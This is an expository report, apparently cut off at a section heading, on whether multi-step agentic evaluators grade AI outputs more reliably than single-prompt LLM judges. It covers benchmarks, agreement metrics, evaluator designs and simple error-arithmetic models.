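# Agentic evaluators and single-prompt judges: does a multi-step procedure make model-based grading more reliable?

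## Single-prompt judges, agentic evaluators and how agreement is measured

A model-based grader is a large language model instructed to assess another model's output. Researchers and companies use such graders because people are slow and expensive, and older automatic scores, which count how many words an answer shares with a reference text, capture little of what makes an essay or a piece of advice good. The simplest kind, the single-prompt judge, receives everything in one prompt, and its reply is the verdict. A newer kind, the agentic evaluator, goes through several steps before the final verdict, such as looking up a claim, running a program, or having a second model challenge the first verdict. These steps take more time and money. Testing whether they make the verdicts more reliable requires defining what counts as a step and what counts as reliable.

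### Why models grade models

Leaderboards are the most visible use of model-based grading. An early example is *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), a public ranking of chatbots by the research group LMSYS. It has one column of scores from OpenAI's model GPT-4 and another based on 42,000 anonymous human votes. The automatic benchmarks AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench use a strong model to compare two systems' answers to each question, then combine the results into a ranking. *ReIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined this practice at length.

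Developers also use grades to train models. A reward model is a model trained to score the quality of a text. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists three uses for reward models: providing the target when developers train a chatbot by reinforcement learning, filtering training data, and picking the best of several candidate answers. A grading mistake does more harm in training than on a leaderboard, because training pushes the new model towards whatever the grader rewards. Safety testing is a third use of grades. For the safety part of their benchmark, Malik and colleagues had GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, apply written rubrics to decide whether responses to risky requests had complied properly, and then checked every example by hand.

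*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) divides graders' outputs into scores, preferences and critiques. A score rates one item on a scale, a preference picks the better of two, and a critique describes faults in words. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compares the first two. Preferences are hard to use on a big leaderboard because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Single scores require fewer judgments, but they can miss small differences and may shift when the grading model changes. Most of the shared tests for agentic evaluators use preferences.

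### One call or a loop

A single-prompt judge reads the material in one call and returns a verdict. In the survey by You and colleagues it is a mapping:

ŷ = J(x, C)

Here x is the item under evaluation (one response or a pair), C is the context that comes with it, and ŷ is the verdict. The context may include instructions, a rubric (a written list of criteria), a reference answer or sample gradings, but it is fixed before the model starts. If the verdict depends on whether a program runs or whether a cited court case exists, and nothing in x or C settles the question, the judge can rely only on the model's reasoning and what it learned in training.

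The agentic evaluator replaces the single mapping with a loop:

a_t ∼ π(· | s_t)

o_t = Ω(a_t)

s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t)

ŷ = g(s_T)

The state s_t is everything gathered so far, and s_0 is the item with its initial context. A policy π chooses a check a_t based on the state. Carrying out the check, written Ω, gives a result o_t, and the update rule u adds that result to the state. The loop runs until step T, when g turns the final state into a verdict.

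Suppose an agentic evaluator compares two programs, A and B, written to sort a list of dates. The state s_0 holds the task and the code. In the first check, the evaluator runs both programs on an ordinary list, and both sort it correctly. In the second, it gives them an empty list, and B crashes. The policy can stop after this check, with T = 2, and g returns A. A single-prompt judge would have had to find the crash by reading the code.

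The formulas alone exclude almost nothing. Even asking the same question twice fits them, with "ask again" as the action and a tally as the state. The distinction comes from a condition stated in words, that at least one step must obtain evidence, test something specific, or reconsider a judgment using another check's findings. The result of that step must then be used in a later assessment or the verdict.

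Within a single call, a reasoning model, which is trained to reason at length before it answers, may draft a solution, find a mistake and change its conclusion. You et al. still do not count this or ordinary chain of thought (reasoning that a model writes out before its answer) as agentic evaluation, because neither includes a separate check whose result a later step uses. The distinction concerns only procedure, and the single call may well use more computation than a short chain of prompts.

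The survey also excludes majority voting, such as running a single-prompt judge nine times and taking the most common verdict. This holds even if each call assigns the model a different persona, because the procedure only counts overall verdicts and checks nothing further. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) uses a broader definition that includes committees of judges and debates. This report does not class voting as an agentic evaluator, but does count it as extra procedure because it uses eight more calls and can change the verdict. If a more elaborate evaluator does no better than voting, there is little evidence that its design helps.

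A fixed sequence of prompts counts as an agentic evaluator if the first step retrieves documents or runs tests and the second uses the results to grade, even though no step was chosen along the way. A scripted round of criticism followed by a second assessment also counts. A sequence that writes a grading plan but never carries out the checks in it does not.

Some procedures are hard to classify. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) tried a strategy in which the model first writes criteria for the particular instruction and then receives them in the grading prompt. Read strictly, the survey's rule probably excludes this strategy, because no step tests the responses against one criterion at a time. It does qualify under a simpler rule that counts any chain of linked steps, where one result feeds the next, as an agentic evaluator.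 The simpler rule is more useful for comparing accuracy, because the second call adds cost under either definition and whoever pays for it wants to know how much it improves the grading.

### Taste and correctness in the preference datasets

To check a grader, researchers need a reference label for each item, which is a verdict they accept as correct. For preferences, each item is a preference pair, made up of two responses to the same request and a label for the better one. Studies repeatedly use the same five datasets, whose labels do not all mean the same thing.

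MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, has 80 two-turn questions and answers from six models. Its human labels are about 3,000 votes by 58 expert-level labellers, mostly graduate students, on which answers they preferred.

LLMBar, from Zeng and colleagues, contains 419 pairs of responses in which one follows the instruction and the other does not, though the second often has a more engaging tone. The labels mark which response objectively follows the instruction, and expert annotators agree on 94% of them.

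*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) pairs a correct and an incorrect response from the same model to hard questions with known answers. It has 350 pairs from GPT-4o and 270 from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The labels are based on objective correctness, and the questions cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) pairs each of 1,327 correct responses with a subtly wrong one and presents both in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The labels record correctness, which on safety prompts means whether the model rightly answered or refused. In the hardest comparisons, the wrong response has the more attractive style.

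RewardBench (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,985 prompts across chat, safety and reasoning, each with a chosen and a rejected response. Some labels are based on verifiable faults, such as bugs in code, and others on ratings of chat answers, including some from MT-Bench.

RewardBench also contains all 419 LLMBar pairs, so gains on the two benchmarks partly overlap. The kind of label limits how much extra steps can help. An evaluator can find out which of two programs works by running them, but it can't search for the answer to which of two travel posts about Hawaii is more charming, and people disagree about such questions.

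### Accuracy, chance and consistency

Accuracy is the share of items on which the grader's verdict matches the reference label. Random guessing gets 50% on pairs without ties, but only 25% on most items in RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench, because they have one right response among four. Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original, partly because its questions are harder. Since the format also affects scores, 70% on one test is not equivalent to 70% on the other.

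The agreement rate also depends on how ties are handled. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 66% of MT-Bench votes when they included ties and on 85% when they excluded them. They also counted a verdict as a tie if it changed with the order of the responses. Chance agreement was 33% with ties and 50% without.

Chance-corrected measures try to put such figures on one scale. Cohen's kappa is

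κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed share of matches and p_e is the share that luck would produce, given how often each side uses each label. Zero means no better than luck and 1 means perfect agreement. The correction bites hardest when the labels are lopsided. If 90% of the steps in some piece of work are fine, a grader that answers "fine" every time is 90% accurate and has a kappa of zero.

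Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected if the same labels were assigned at random. Alpha can handle more than two raters, missing ratings, and scores on a scale, where a one-point difference should count less than a five-point difference.

Consistency can be measured without reference labels. For order-swap consistency, the tester shows each pair twice, once in each order, and counts the pairs in which the same response wins both times. A low count suggests position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of its place in the prompt. For rerun consistency, the tester sends the identical prompt again and counts the verdicts that repeat. Many studies, including the ReIFE study by Liu and colleagues, switch off the randomness in the model's output. Reruns then mostly produce the same verdict,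 but swapping the order can still reveal a bias.

A judge can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. Suppose, for example, that a judge always picks the longer response and, when the two are equally long, the one that comes first. The labels A and B stay with the same responses when their order in the prompt changes.

| Pair | Longer response | Reference label | Verdict, A shown first | Rerun, A shown first | Verdict, B shown first |
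|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | A | B | A | A | A |
| 3 | A | A | A | A | A |
| 4 | B | B | B | B | B |
| 5 | B | A | B | B | B |
| 6 | A | B | A | A | A |
| 7 | B | A | B | B | B |
| 8 | B | B | B | B | B |
| 9 | equal | A | A | A | B |
| 10 | A | B | A | A | A |

The rerun repeats all ten verdicts, so rerun consistency is 100%. Swapping the order changes only pair 9, so order-swap consistency is 90%. Krippendorff's alpha between the two orders is 1 − 0.100/0.521, or about 0.81. The judge looks dependable on these figures.

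But with A shown first, the judge matches only five of the ten labels. It answers A six times, and the labels favour A five times, so p_e is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is zero. The verdicts follow length and carry no information about quality. Nine votes would not help, because all nine would be the same.

The table also shows that accuracy depends on how the verdicts from the two orders are combined. In ReIFE, Liu and colleagues average the accuracy over both orders, which here gives 45%. Tan and colleagues use a stricter rule that counts contradictory verdicts as wrong, which gives 40%. The gap widens quickly with position bias. A judge that always picks the first response scores 50% under the averaging rule and 0% under the strict rule. Guessing at random, independently for each order, scores 25% under the strict rule because both guesses have to be right. Several judges on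 JudgeBench score between 25% and 50%. Tan and colleagues treat 50% as the level of random guessing, but a score in that range may reflect verdicts that change with the order more than verdicts that are consistently wrong.

Inconsistency limits a judge's accuracy. When a verdict flips with the order of the answers, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, so a judge that flips on a share d of the pairs can have an accuracy of at most 1 − d/2, averaged over both orders. A perfectly consistent judge can still have any accuracy from 0 to 1.

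Consistency and accuracy also diverge in real graders, though less starkly. Zheng and colleagues raised GPT-4's order-swap consistency from 65.0% to 77.5% by adding sample judgments to the prompt, but they kept the plain prompt, partly because of cost and partly because "high consistency may not imply high accuracy". On LLMBar, Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge each pair in both orders and reconcile any contradiction, which gave 97.5% agreement between orders and 83.0% accuracy. Having GPT-4 first write its own answer as a reference for the comparison was less consistent, with 89.8% agreement between orders, but more accurate, at 85.2%.

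### The same model and the same budget

If an agentic evaluator built on one model scores 75% and a single-prompt judge built on another scores 65%, we learn almost nothing about the effect of procedure, because the models also differ. In ReIFE, Liu and colleagues separate the base model from the evaluation protocol, which is the set of prompts and steps used to grade with it. The base model usually matters more. With one simple protocol, the 38 base models tested ranged from 49.6% to 85.7% in average accuracy.

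On JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 50.9% to 56.6% by replacing a bare request for a preference with the longer Arena-Hard prompt. Accuracy rose to 80.9% when they kept the Arena-Hard prompt and replaced GPT-4o with o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, set to high effort. Changing the model can easily affect accuracy much more than changing the protocol, so a fair test of extra steps holds the base model fixed.

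Published comparisons often don't hold the base model and training constant. The survey by You and colleagues compares five agentic evaluators with three reasoning reward models, and both the base models and the training vary. Two of the five evaluators run on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but the table doesn't include a score for Qwen3-8B as a single-prompt judge. One of those two, Multi-Agent Verification, scores 44.8% on JudgeBench, against 67.7% for the reward model RM-R1. That 23-point gap could come from the extra steps, the base model or RM-R1's specialised training. The table is therefore a fair guide to which finished systems do well on these tests, but it isn't evidence for or against adding steps.

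Evaluators with the same base model can still use different amounts of computation. On JudgeBench, o3-mini's score rose from 70.6% at low reasoning effort to 76.6% at medium and 80.9% at high, with the same prompt and a single call each time. An evaluator that makes nine calls may therefore beat a single call only because it uses more computation. A matched-budget baseline can test this by giving a simple judge about as many calls, or as much computation, as the complex evaluator. The baseline could be nine votes by a single-prompt judge or one call with a larger allowance for reasoning.

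The number of calls is a crude measure for matching budgets, since one call to a reasoning model can produce more text than nine short ones. Tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, are a better measure, and money is better still when searches and code execution add to the cost. The plain single call is also worth reporting, because buyers need to know whether the extra procedure improves on the cheapest option. Researchers can use the matched-budget baseline to tell whether the design of the steps produced the improvement.

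Even then, small differences may be due to chance. On JudgeBench's 350 GPT-4o pairs, a judge whose true accuracy is 60% will score more than 2.5 points above or below that about one time in three, just because of which questions happen to be in the set. Running both graders on the same pairs removes some but not all of this noise.

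## How agentic evaluators are built

The simplest design adds one model call before a single-prompt judge's verdict. Larger designs split the grading into parts, have several copies of a model debate, or give the model a search engine and a code interpreter. Each added step can supply something the single-prompt judge lacked, but it can also introduce a mistake that later steps build on.

### Fixed chains of reasoning

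In the criteria-first strategy of Zeng and colleagues, one call writes a list of criteria and a second uses it to grade. If the instruction is to summarise a report in three sentences for a ten-year-old, a good list includes the length limit, which makes the second call less likely to rate a fluent six-sentence summary highly. If the list omits the limit, the second call may fail to apply it, even though the instruction is still in the prompt.

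Alternatively, the first call can answer the request, and the second can compare both responses with that reference answer. This suits questions with one right answer. But if the model can't solve the problem, it writes a wrong reference answer and may mark down a correct response for differing from it.

A grading prompt in *PopAlign* (2024), a paper on training chatbots, combines both stages in one call. The model must first write its own answer, then compare the two responses with it and correct any mistakes. One call costs less than two, but the model sees both responses before it writes its answer, so it may copy an error from one of them. With two calls, it can write its answer without seeing either response.

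*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) has the model write the grading procedure once for a whole task. The first prompt contains a description of the task (such as rating summaries of news articles), the definition of one criterion (such as coherence), and the heading "Evaluation Steps". The model then writes the steps. For coherence, the steps are to find the article's main points, check whether the summary presents them in a clear and logical order, and give a score from 1 to 5. Each later prompt combines this text with one article and one summary, and the model returns only a number.

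The final score is an average over the numbers the model might have returned:

score = Σ p(s_i) × s_i

Here p(s_i) is the probability that the model gives the score s_i. These probabilities were not available for GPT-4 at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them by running the prompt 20 times. For example, a summary that gets a 2 in nine runs, a 3 in ten and a 4 in one has a final score of 2.6. A summary that gets a 3 in 14 runs and a 4 in six has a final score of 3.3. Using the most common score instead would give both summaries a 3.

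G-Eval uses the same steps for every item, so it is in effect a single-prompt judge with a model-written rubric, and You and colleagues classify it that way. A gap in the steps affects every item. In the G-Eval paper's example, the summary says Paul Merson came on as a substitute in a football match, but the article says it was Andros Townsend. The steps for coherence don't cover factual errors, so catching this one requires a separate prompt on consistency with the article.

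In *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) train a model called EvalPlanner to write a new plan for each request. It outputs the plan, its execution on the two responses, and the verdict. The plans and executions in the training examples come from separate calls. The first call is given only the request, so the plan can't favour either response, and the second applies the plan to the pair. For each request, the researchers sample five plans and eight executions of each plan, half of them with the responses in the opposite order. They then train the model to prefer the combinations of plan and execution that reached the correct verdict.

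After training, EvalPlanner receives the request and both responses together and writes all three parts in a single call. You et al. include it among their agentic evaluators, but the single call makes it closer to a single-prompt judge with trained reasoning. It also has no tools. One of its plans for a coding task includes running the function on several inputs, but the model can't execute code and has to work out the results by reasoning.

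A mistake in the plan can also carry through to the judgment. In one example, the request is to extract the name and type of a restaurant from a text about "a French pub called The Phoenix". EvalPlanner's plan includes a reference answer that gives the type as "French pub". Both responses say "pub", which is a good answer, but when EvalPlanner executes the plan, it faults both for leaving out "French". The better response still wins because the other lists extra details that the request ruled out, but a response that said "French pub" would have had an undeserved advantage. You et al. call this risk upstream lock-in, where a flawed rubric or extraction constrains every judgment that depends on it.

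### Splitting by aspect

A single grading call has to weigh all criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, at once. *Branch-Solve-Merge Improves Large Language Model Evaluation and Generation* (Saha, Levy and colleagues, 2023) uses a separate call for each criterion. In the "branch" call, the model receives only the question and writes a list of criteria with short descriptions, choosing how many to include. For a question about a trip to Hawaii, the list includes relevance and clarity, and for a coding question it includes code correctness and readability.

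Each "solve" call then receives the question, both responses and one criterion, and returns a score for each response, for example from 1 to 5, with an explanation. The solve calls don't see each other's scores, so a good impression on one criterion should be less likely to raise the scores on the others. To merge the results, the program either adds up the scores or makes one more call, in which the model reads the scores and explanations and picks a winner.

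The program does this with the responses in both orders and declares a tie unless the same response wins both times. With five criteria, that takes at least 11 calls, one to write the list and ten to apply it.

Adding up the scores treats all the criteria as equally important. Suppose response A scores 5 on relevance, clarity, structure and tone but 2 on accuracy, while B scores 4 on those four and 5 on accuracy. A wins by 22 to 21 despite its factual errors. Clarity and structure also overlap, so a well-organised response may get credit twice for the same merit. A model that merges the scores can give accuracy more weight, but it may weigh the same scores differently from one pair to the next. Neither method can make up for a criterion that the branch call left out.

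In Multi-Agent Verification, one of the evaluators in the survey by You and colleagues, each verifier checks one aspect of a response and approves or rejects it. The response's score is the number of approvals.

### Debate among roles

In a debate, the calls receive each other's output. *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses several copies of one base model as referees. Each referee receives the question, both responses, the discussion so far and a role description, such as critic, scientist or member of the general public. By default, two referees take two turns each, which requires four calls for each order in which the responses are presented.

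ChatEval has three ways of sharing the discussion among its referees. By default, they speak in turn and read everything said before, so the first speaker can sway the others before they have formed an opinion. In the second, they all write at the same time, which removes that effect, and read each other's comments in the next round. The third adds a call that summarises each round for all the referees. This keeps the prompts short, but an objection may be lost if the summary leaves it out.

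The referees do not have to agree. After the last round, ChatEval takes a majority vote if they are choosing between responses and an average if they are giving scores.

In one example, referees called Alice, Bob and Carol compare two lists of tips for dealing with stress. Alice prefers the second list because it has more detail, Bob points out that the first is more concise, and Carol rates them equally. The debate ends in a tie, which matches the human label. None of the referees checks whether a tip such as aromatherapy relieves stress. They are copies of the same base model, so their arguments draw only on the two lists and what that model learned in training. Debate can draw attention to something one referee overlooked, but it can't supply a fact missing from both of those sources.

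Other debates give the agents different roles. In DEBATE, one of several that Yu describes, a scorer proposes a grade, a critic looks for faults in it, and a commander runs the exchange. CourtEval also has a defender, and the grader revises the first score after reading both sides. MAJ-EVAL takes its roles from documents about the subject. For a medical summary, groups of agents might represent doctors, patients and carers, with each group debating internally before an aggregator combines their views.

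Critics of this kind are told to find fault whether or not there is any. The debate introduces an error if the scorer changes a correct grade in response to a confident but mistaken objection.

### Evaluators that use tools

In an evaluator with tools, the model writes a search query or a program, other software runs it, and the result goes into a later prompt. Code execution and search were the most common tools among the 34 tool-using judges that You and colleagues catalogued.

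Many fact-checkers follow the pattern of SAFE, which Google DeepMind introduced in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). SAFE splits a long answer into individual facts, runs Google searches on each one, and has a language model decide whether the results support that fact.

The evaluator in *SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) searches in a loop. It writes a query, summarises the results, reflects on the summary and uses that reflection to write the next query. If the question is who captains a football team and the first search returns last season's captain, the next query can add the year. An earlier version, *SAGE* (2025), contrasts this loop with evaluators that search only once, and treats the extra searches as worthwhile for ambiguous cases.

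In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), from Apple and the University of Cambridge, present the Evaluation Agent, which combines a fact-checker based on SAFE, a code checker and a maths checker. The code checker uses OpenAI's code interpreter, which can write its own tests for a program, run them and draw a conclusion. The final decision step receives only that conclusion, so if a correct program fails because the interpreter wrote a faulty test, the error can't be detected at that step.

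Search has its own risks, because the top-ranked page may be out of date and a web page can contain text written to manipulate the model that reads it. If the item being graded is an AI agent's work, the evidence may be in files on a computer instead of on the web. Yu describes an evaluator by Zhuge and colleagues that checks a coding agent's files against each requirement.

### Fixed, chosen and revised steps

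You et al. classify evaluators by what determines their steps. Some steps are the same for every item, so a long procedure can still be inflexible. Others depend on the item, such as writing criteria for a particular question. The most flexible steps depend on what earlier checks found, such as trying a new query after a search fails. Most evaluators combine these types of steps.

| Evaluator | Same for every item | Chosen from the item | Revised in light of results |
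|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval | Grading steps and scoring form | Nothing | Nothing |
| Branch-Solve-Merge | Order of the three stages | Criteria and how many there are | Nothing |
| ChatEval | Roles, speaking order, number of rounds | Nothing | Nothing |
| Evaluation Agent | Order of the stages | Which tools run, which facts to check | Number of searches for a fact, up to a limit |
| SAGE | The search-and-reflect loop | First query | Later queries |

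ChatEval's entry in the last column is blank because its procedure stays the same from round to round, even though the arguments change. A referee can't call for a new kind of check when a claim looks doubtful. A system doesn't need a clever model to revise its steps, since a simple rule such as "stop testing if the program crashes" also lets a result change what happens next.

An evaluator with fixed steps makes a predictable number of model calls, and its mistakes are easy to trace, but it runs some checks that are irrelevant to the item. An evaluator that chooses its steps at the start can skip those checks, but it may not detect a bad choice. One that revises its steps along the way can correct a bad choice, but it can also pursue a wrong line of inquiry further, and the number of calls is unpredictable. Findeis and colleagues tried giving the model more freedom in early prototypes but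 found them much less reliable, so they settled on a fixed order of stages.

You et al. found that most agentic evaluators keep their findings only while they work on the current item. A few store past failures or useful critiques for later cases. Such an evaluator may learn from its mistakes, but its verdict on an item can then depend on which items it graded before.

### When to stop

An evaluator with a fixed number of steps stops after the last one, which limits the compute it uses but doesn't guarantee a sound verdict. In a debate, for example, a referee may raise the decisive objection at the end of the final round, too late for the others to respond.

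Under a consensus rule, the discussion stops when the referees agree. Their agreement is weak evidence that the verdict is correct if they are copies of one base model, because they share its knowledge and biases. If they all believe the same falsehood, they will agree in the first round. A referee with a correct minority view may also give in to the majority.

Another rule stops the process when a further round leaves the verdict unchanged. CollabEval, one of the debate systems in the survey, checks for both agreement and unchanged results, and has a final judge decide the verdict. But a judge that graded only by length would meet the unchanged-verdict rule at the first check. In a debate, the vote count can also stay the same when referees change their minds. If two referees disagree and each persuades the other, the vote is still one to one.

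Evaluators that search can stop when they have enough evidence, but the same model usually reads the evidence and decides whether it is enough. It may stop after finding one page that supports a claim, even if the next page would have shown that the first was out of date. Some systems gather evidence both for and against a claim and keep looking until the model is clearly more confident in one side. This guards against one-sided searches only if the model's confidence is reliable. You et al. warn that agreement, stability and sufficient evidence do not by themselves show that confidence is reliable.

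All these rules also need an upper limit, because the referees may never agree and the evidence may never be sufficient. An evaluator that reaches the limit still has to return a verdict, and unless it also reports why it stopped, readers can't tell that verdict from one that met the rule.

### A pair of factual answers, step by step

One of the test items that Findeis and colleagues made for the Evaluation Agent asks what inspired the design of the Leaning Tower of Pisa. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote both answers. The researchers then added one to three factual errors to one answer and corrected any obvious errors they noticed in the other. The reference label marks Text B as the better answer. Among other differences, Text A gives the tower nine storeys, while Text B correctly gives it eight.

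The agent begins with a set of domain questions, which the model answers separately for each text. The model decides whether the text contains facts that a web search could check, whether it reads like a wiki page, and whether it is a solution to a maths problem or gives a word count. It also rates from 0 to 5 how confident it is that a search would help, and decides whether running code might be useful and whether there is arithmetic to check. Both Pisa texts should qualify for fact-checking but not for running code.

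The agent can choose the wrong tool at this step. Findeis and colleagues examined 30 of the agent's failures on other kinds of request and found this problem in nine. In some of the nine, the user had asked for something dangerous, and the right choice was the response that refused. Instead, the agent fact-checked the responses and picked the more accurate one.

The domain questions also determine whether the agent uses its tools at all. If no tool seems useful for either text, the baseline, an ordinary single-prompt judge, decides the verdict. This would probably happen with two poems about Pisa. If tools seem useful for only one text, the agent uses the baseline half the time, chosen at random. A poem paired with a list of dates could therefore get a different verdict on a rerun, even if every model call gave the same output. Once the tools have run, the agent can't fall back to the baseline,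 however little they find.

The fact-checker goes ahead with the Pisa texts. Its first call splits a text into single facts and leaves out anything that a web search can't verify. If it also leaves out a planted error, no later step will check that error. The call can also change the meaning of a claim. Text A blames the lean on the foundation "and possibly sabotage", so a fact that drops "possibly" is stronger than the original.

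The next call rewrites each fact to make sense on its own, using the question and the full text as context. Text A mentions "the final design", so the model has to specify which building the design was for. If it attaches the claim to the cathedral next door, the search may return accurate information about the wrong building.

The model then looks up each fact, with a default limit of three searches. Another model call reads the results, gives a short justification and marks the fact true or false. It has no "unclear" option, so it may mark a true fact false if the results don't mention it. The model may also rely on an unreliable page or misread the results, and no separate step checks its reading.

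If everything goes well, the claims about the storeys pass through the agent like this:

| Stage | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| After splitting | The final design included nine storeys. | The structure has eight storeys. |
| After rewriting | The final design of the Leaning Tower of Pisa included nine storeys. | The Leaning Tower of Pisa has eight storeys. |
| After searching | False | True |
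| Passed to the final call | The rewritten fact with a red cross | The rewritten fact with a green tick |

The final call receives the question, both texts and both lists of ticks and crosses. It returns a short justification and its choice of the better text, and ties are not allowed. If each text contains ten facts, comparing the pair takes 45 model calls, not counting any that write search queries, and up to 60 searches.

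The prompt for this call doesn't specify how much the marks should count. SAFE includes a step that checks whether each fact is relevant to the question, but the Evaluation Agent omits it, so the model has to decide which facts matter during the final call. A wrong number of visitors gets the same red cross as a wrong architectural style, though only the style bears on what inspired the tower. If the model just counts crosses, a longer text is at a disadvantage because it contains more facts that could be wrong. The model may also give the marks too little weight and choose the text that reads better, in which case the searches didn't help.

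The final call receives the marks but not the search results or reasoning behind them. Suppose the search for the number of storeys finds a travel page that wrongly says nine. Text A, which makes the same mistake, gets a tick, and Text B gets a cross despite having the correct number. A plain judge might have preferred Text B, but the final call has what looks like a verified reason to choose Text A.

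## When extra steps should help: what simple models predict

In the Pisa example, a bad web page could turn a right verdict into a wrong one, and a good page could do the opposite. The four models below use simple arithmetic to suggest when each effect should be larger. They are deliberately crude, assuming that error rates stay fixed and, in places, that errors are independent. Their numbers are illustrative except where a named study measured them.

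### Corrections against new errors

Suppose a single-prompt judge gives the right verdict on a share a of the items, and a further step then revises its verdicts. The step corrects a share c of the wrong ones and overturns a share h of the right ones. Accuracy changes by

c(1 − a) − h·a

Suppose the extra step corrects c = 30% of wrong verdicts and overturns h = 5% of right ones. If the judge starts at 80% accuracy, then out of 100 pairs the step corrects 6 of the 20 wrong verdicts and overturns 4 of the 80 right ones, a gain of 2 points. If the judge starts at 90%, the step corrects 3 of 10 and overturns 4.5 of 90, a loss of 1.5 points. The step's rates are the same in both cases, but the more accurate judge leaves fewer wrong verdicts to correct and more right ones to overturn. The break-even point is a starting accuracy of c/(c + h), here about 86%.

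Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that the formula holds exactly for any before-and-after comparison on the same items, but it predicts results on other items only if we assume that c and h stay the same. Reitich also shows that the requirement tightens quickly as starting accuracy rises. At 75%, c must be more than 3 times h, and at 95% it must be more than 19 times h. A step that overturns 6% of correct verdicts therefore can't improve a judge that starts at 95% accuracy, even if it fixes every mistake.

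*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) measured both rates for open models that revised their own answers without new evidence. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, Llama-3.1-70B repaired 35.0% of its wrong answers and overturned 5.4% of its right ones. It made 122 repairs and 159 new errors, so its accuracy fell by 1.1 points from about 89%. Olmo-3.1-32B repaired only 20.7% of its wrong answers but overturned only 1.4% of its right ones, and its accuracy rose by 1.7 points. These models were answering questions, not grading, but the same arithmetic applies to a choice between two responses.

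With only two possible verdicts, every change is either a correction or a new error, so an extra step helps only if more than half of the changed verdicts end up right. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) reports this share for debates about whether a source text supports a claim. It was 54.3% on one dataset, 50.2% on another and 29.6% on a third.

Repeating the step doesn't remove the limit. According to *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025), if the two rates stay constant from round to round, the chance of a right answer converges to c/(c + h). With the rates above, a judge that starts at 80% rises to 82%, then 83.3%, and levels off near 86%, while one that starts at 90% falls towards the same level.

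The weakest assumption is that c doesn't depend on a. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. Calculation slips made up 62% of errors by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, but 22% of errors by the stronger DeepSeek model. A slip is easier to spot on a second look than a mistaken approach. If the proposal is right, c falls as a rises, which would fit the finding that weaker models gain more from extra steps. But a stronger model may also overturn fewer right answers, so the net effect is uncertain.

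The instructions matter too. Zhang found that prompts pressing a model to switch its answer introduced more errors than they fixed, so debates that require a critic to find fault may have the same problem. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science questions, self-correction worsened 342 answers and improved 233. In about 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had criticised something that was correct. The loss was largest on the easy questions.

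An evaluator can be more accurate if it revises only some of its verdicts. When Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, revised every answer on BoolQ, its accuracy fell from 80.8% to 72.3%. Zhang trained a filter to predict from the first answer whether a revision would help, and using the filter raised accuracy to 86.0%. But on a test of causal reasoning, another model's accuracy rose from 56.1% to 83.7% when it revised every answer and stayed at 56.1% with the filter. Zhang treats these results as exploratory.

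### Errors that compound along a chain

Suppose a fact-checking evaluator works in five steps. If all five are necessary, each is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, they all succeed with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives a longer example, in which each step is right 99% of the time and the chance of a perfect run falls below one half at 69 steps.

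The 77% figure is the chance of a flawless run, and the evaluator's accuracy can be higher because a run with a failed step can still reach the right verdict. If the evaluator does no better than a coin flip on a preference pair after a failed step, its accuracy is 0.77 + 0.23 × 0.5, or about 89%. It would drop to 77% only if every failed run led to the wrong verdict. A false fact marked as verified could have that effect.

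The errors are also unlikely to be independent. All five steps could succeed on as many as 95% of the items if the same obscure claims cause every step to fail, or on as few as 75% if no two steps fail on the same item. The estimate that assumes independence is therefore close to the bottom of the possible range, provided each step is right 95% of the time overall.

Redundancy makes the chain much more reliable. If three independent calls carry out each step and the majority decides, each step is right 99.3% of the time and the whole chain 96% of the time, but this takes 15 calls instead of five. A check at the end adds only one call. If it repairs 60% of the failed runs and spoils 2% of the good ones, the share of sound results rises from 77% to 89%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), which uses the same multiplication for long tasks, notes that real models may correct their own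 mistakes along the way and that their accuracy per step isn't constant.

A check can only fix errors it can detect. To catch a misread page in the Pisa example, the final call would need the search results as well as the ticks and crosses, which would make the prompt longer.

Some evaluators run checks separately rather than in a chain, and any one check can reject the response. Suppose three independent checks each catch 70% of serious faults and wrongly reject 5% of good responses. Together they catch 97% of the faults but reject 14% of the good responses. This design suits safety screening, where a missed fault does more harm than a false alarm. For picking the better of two good essays, the extra false alarms could easily outweigh the benefit.

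### Votes that are not independent

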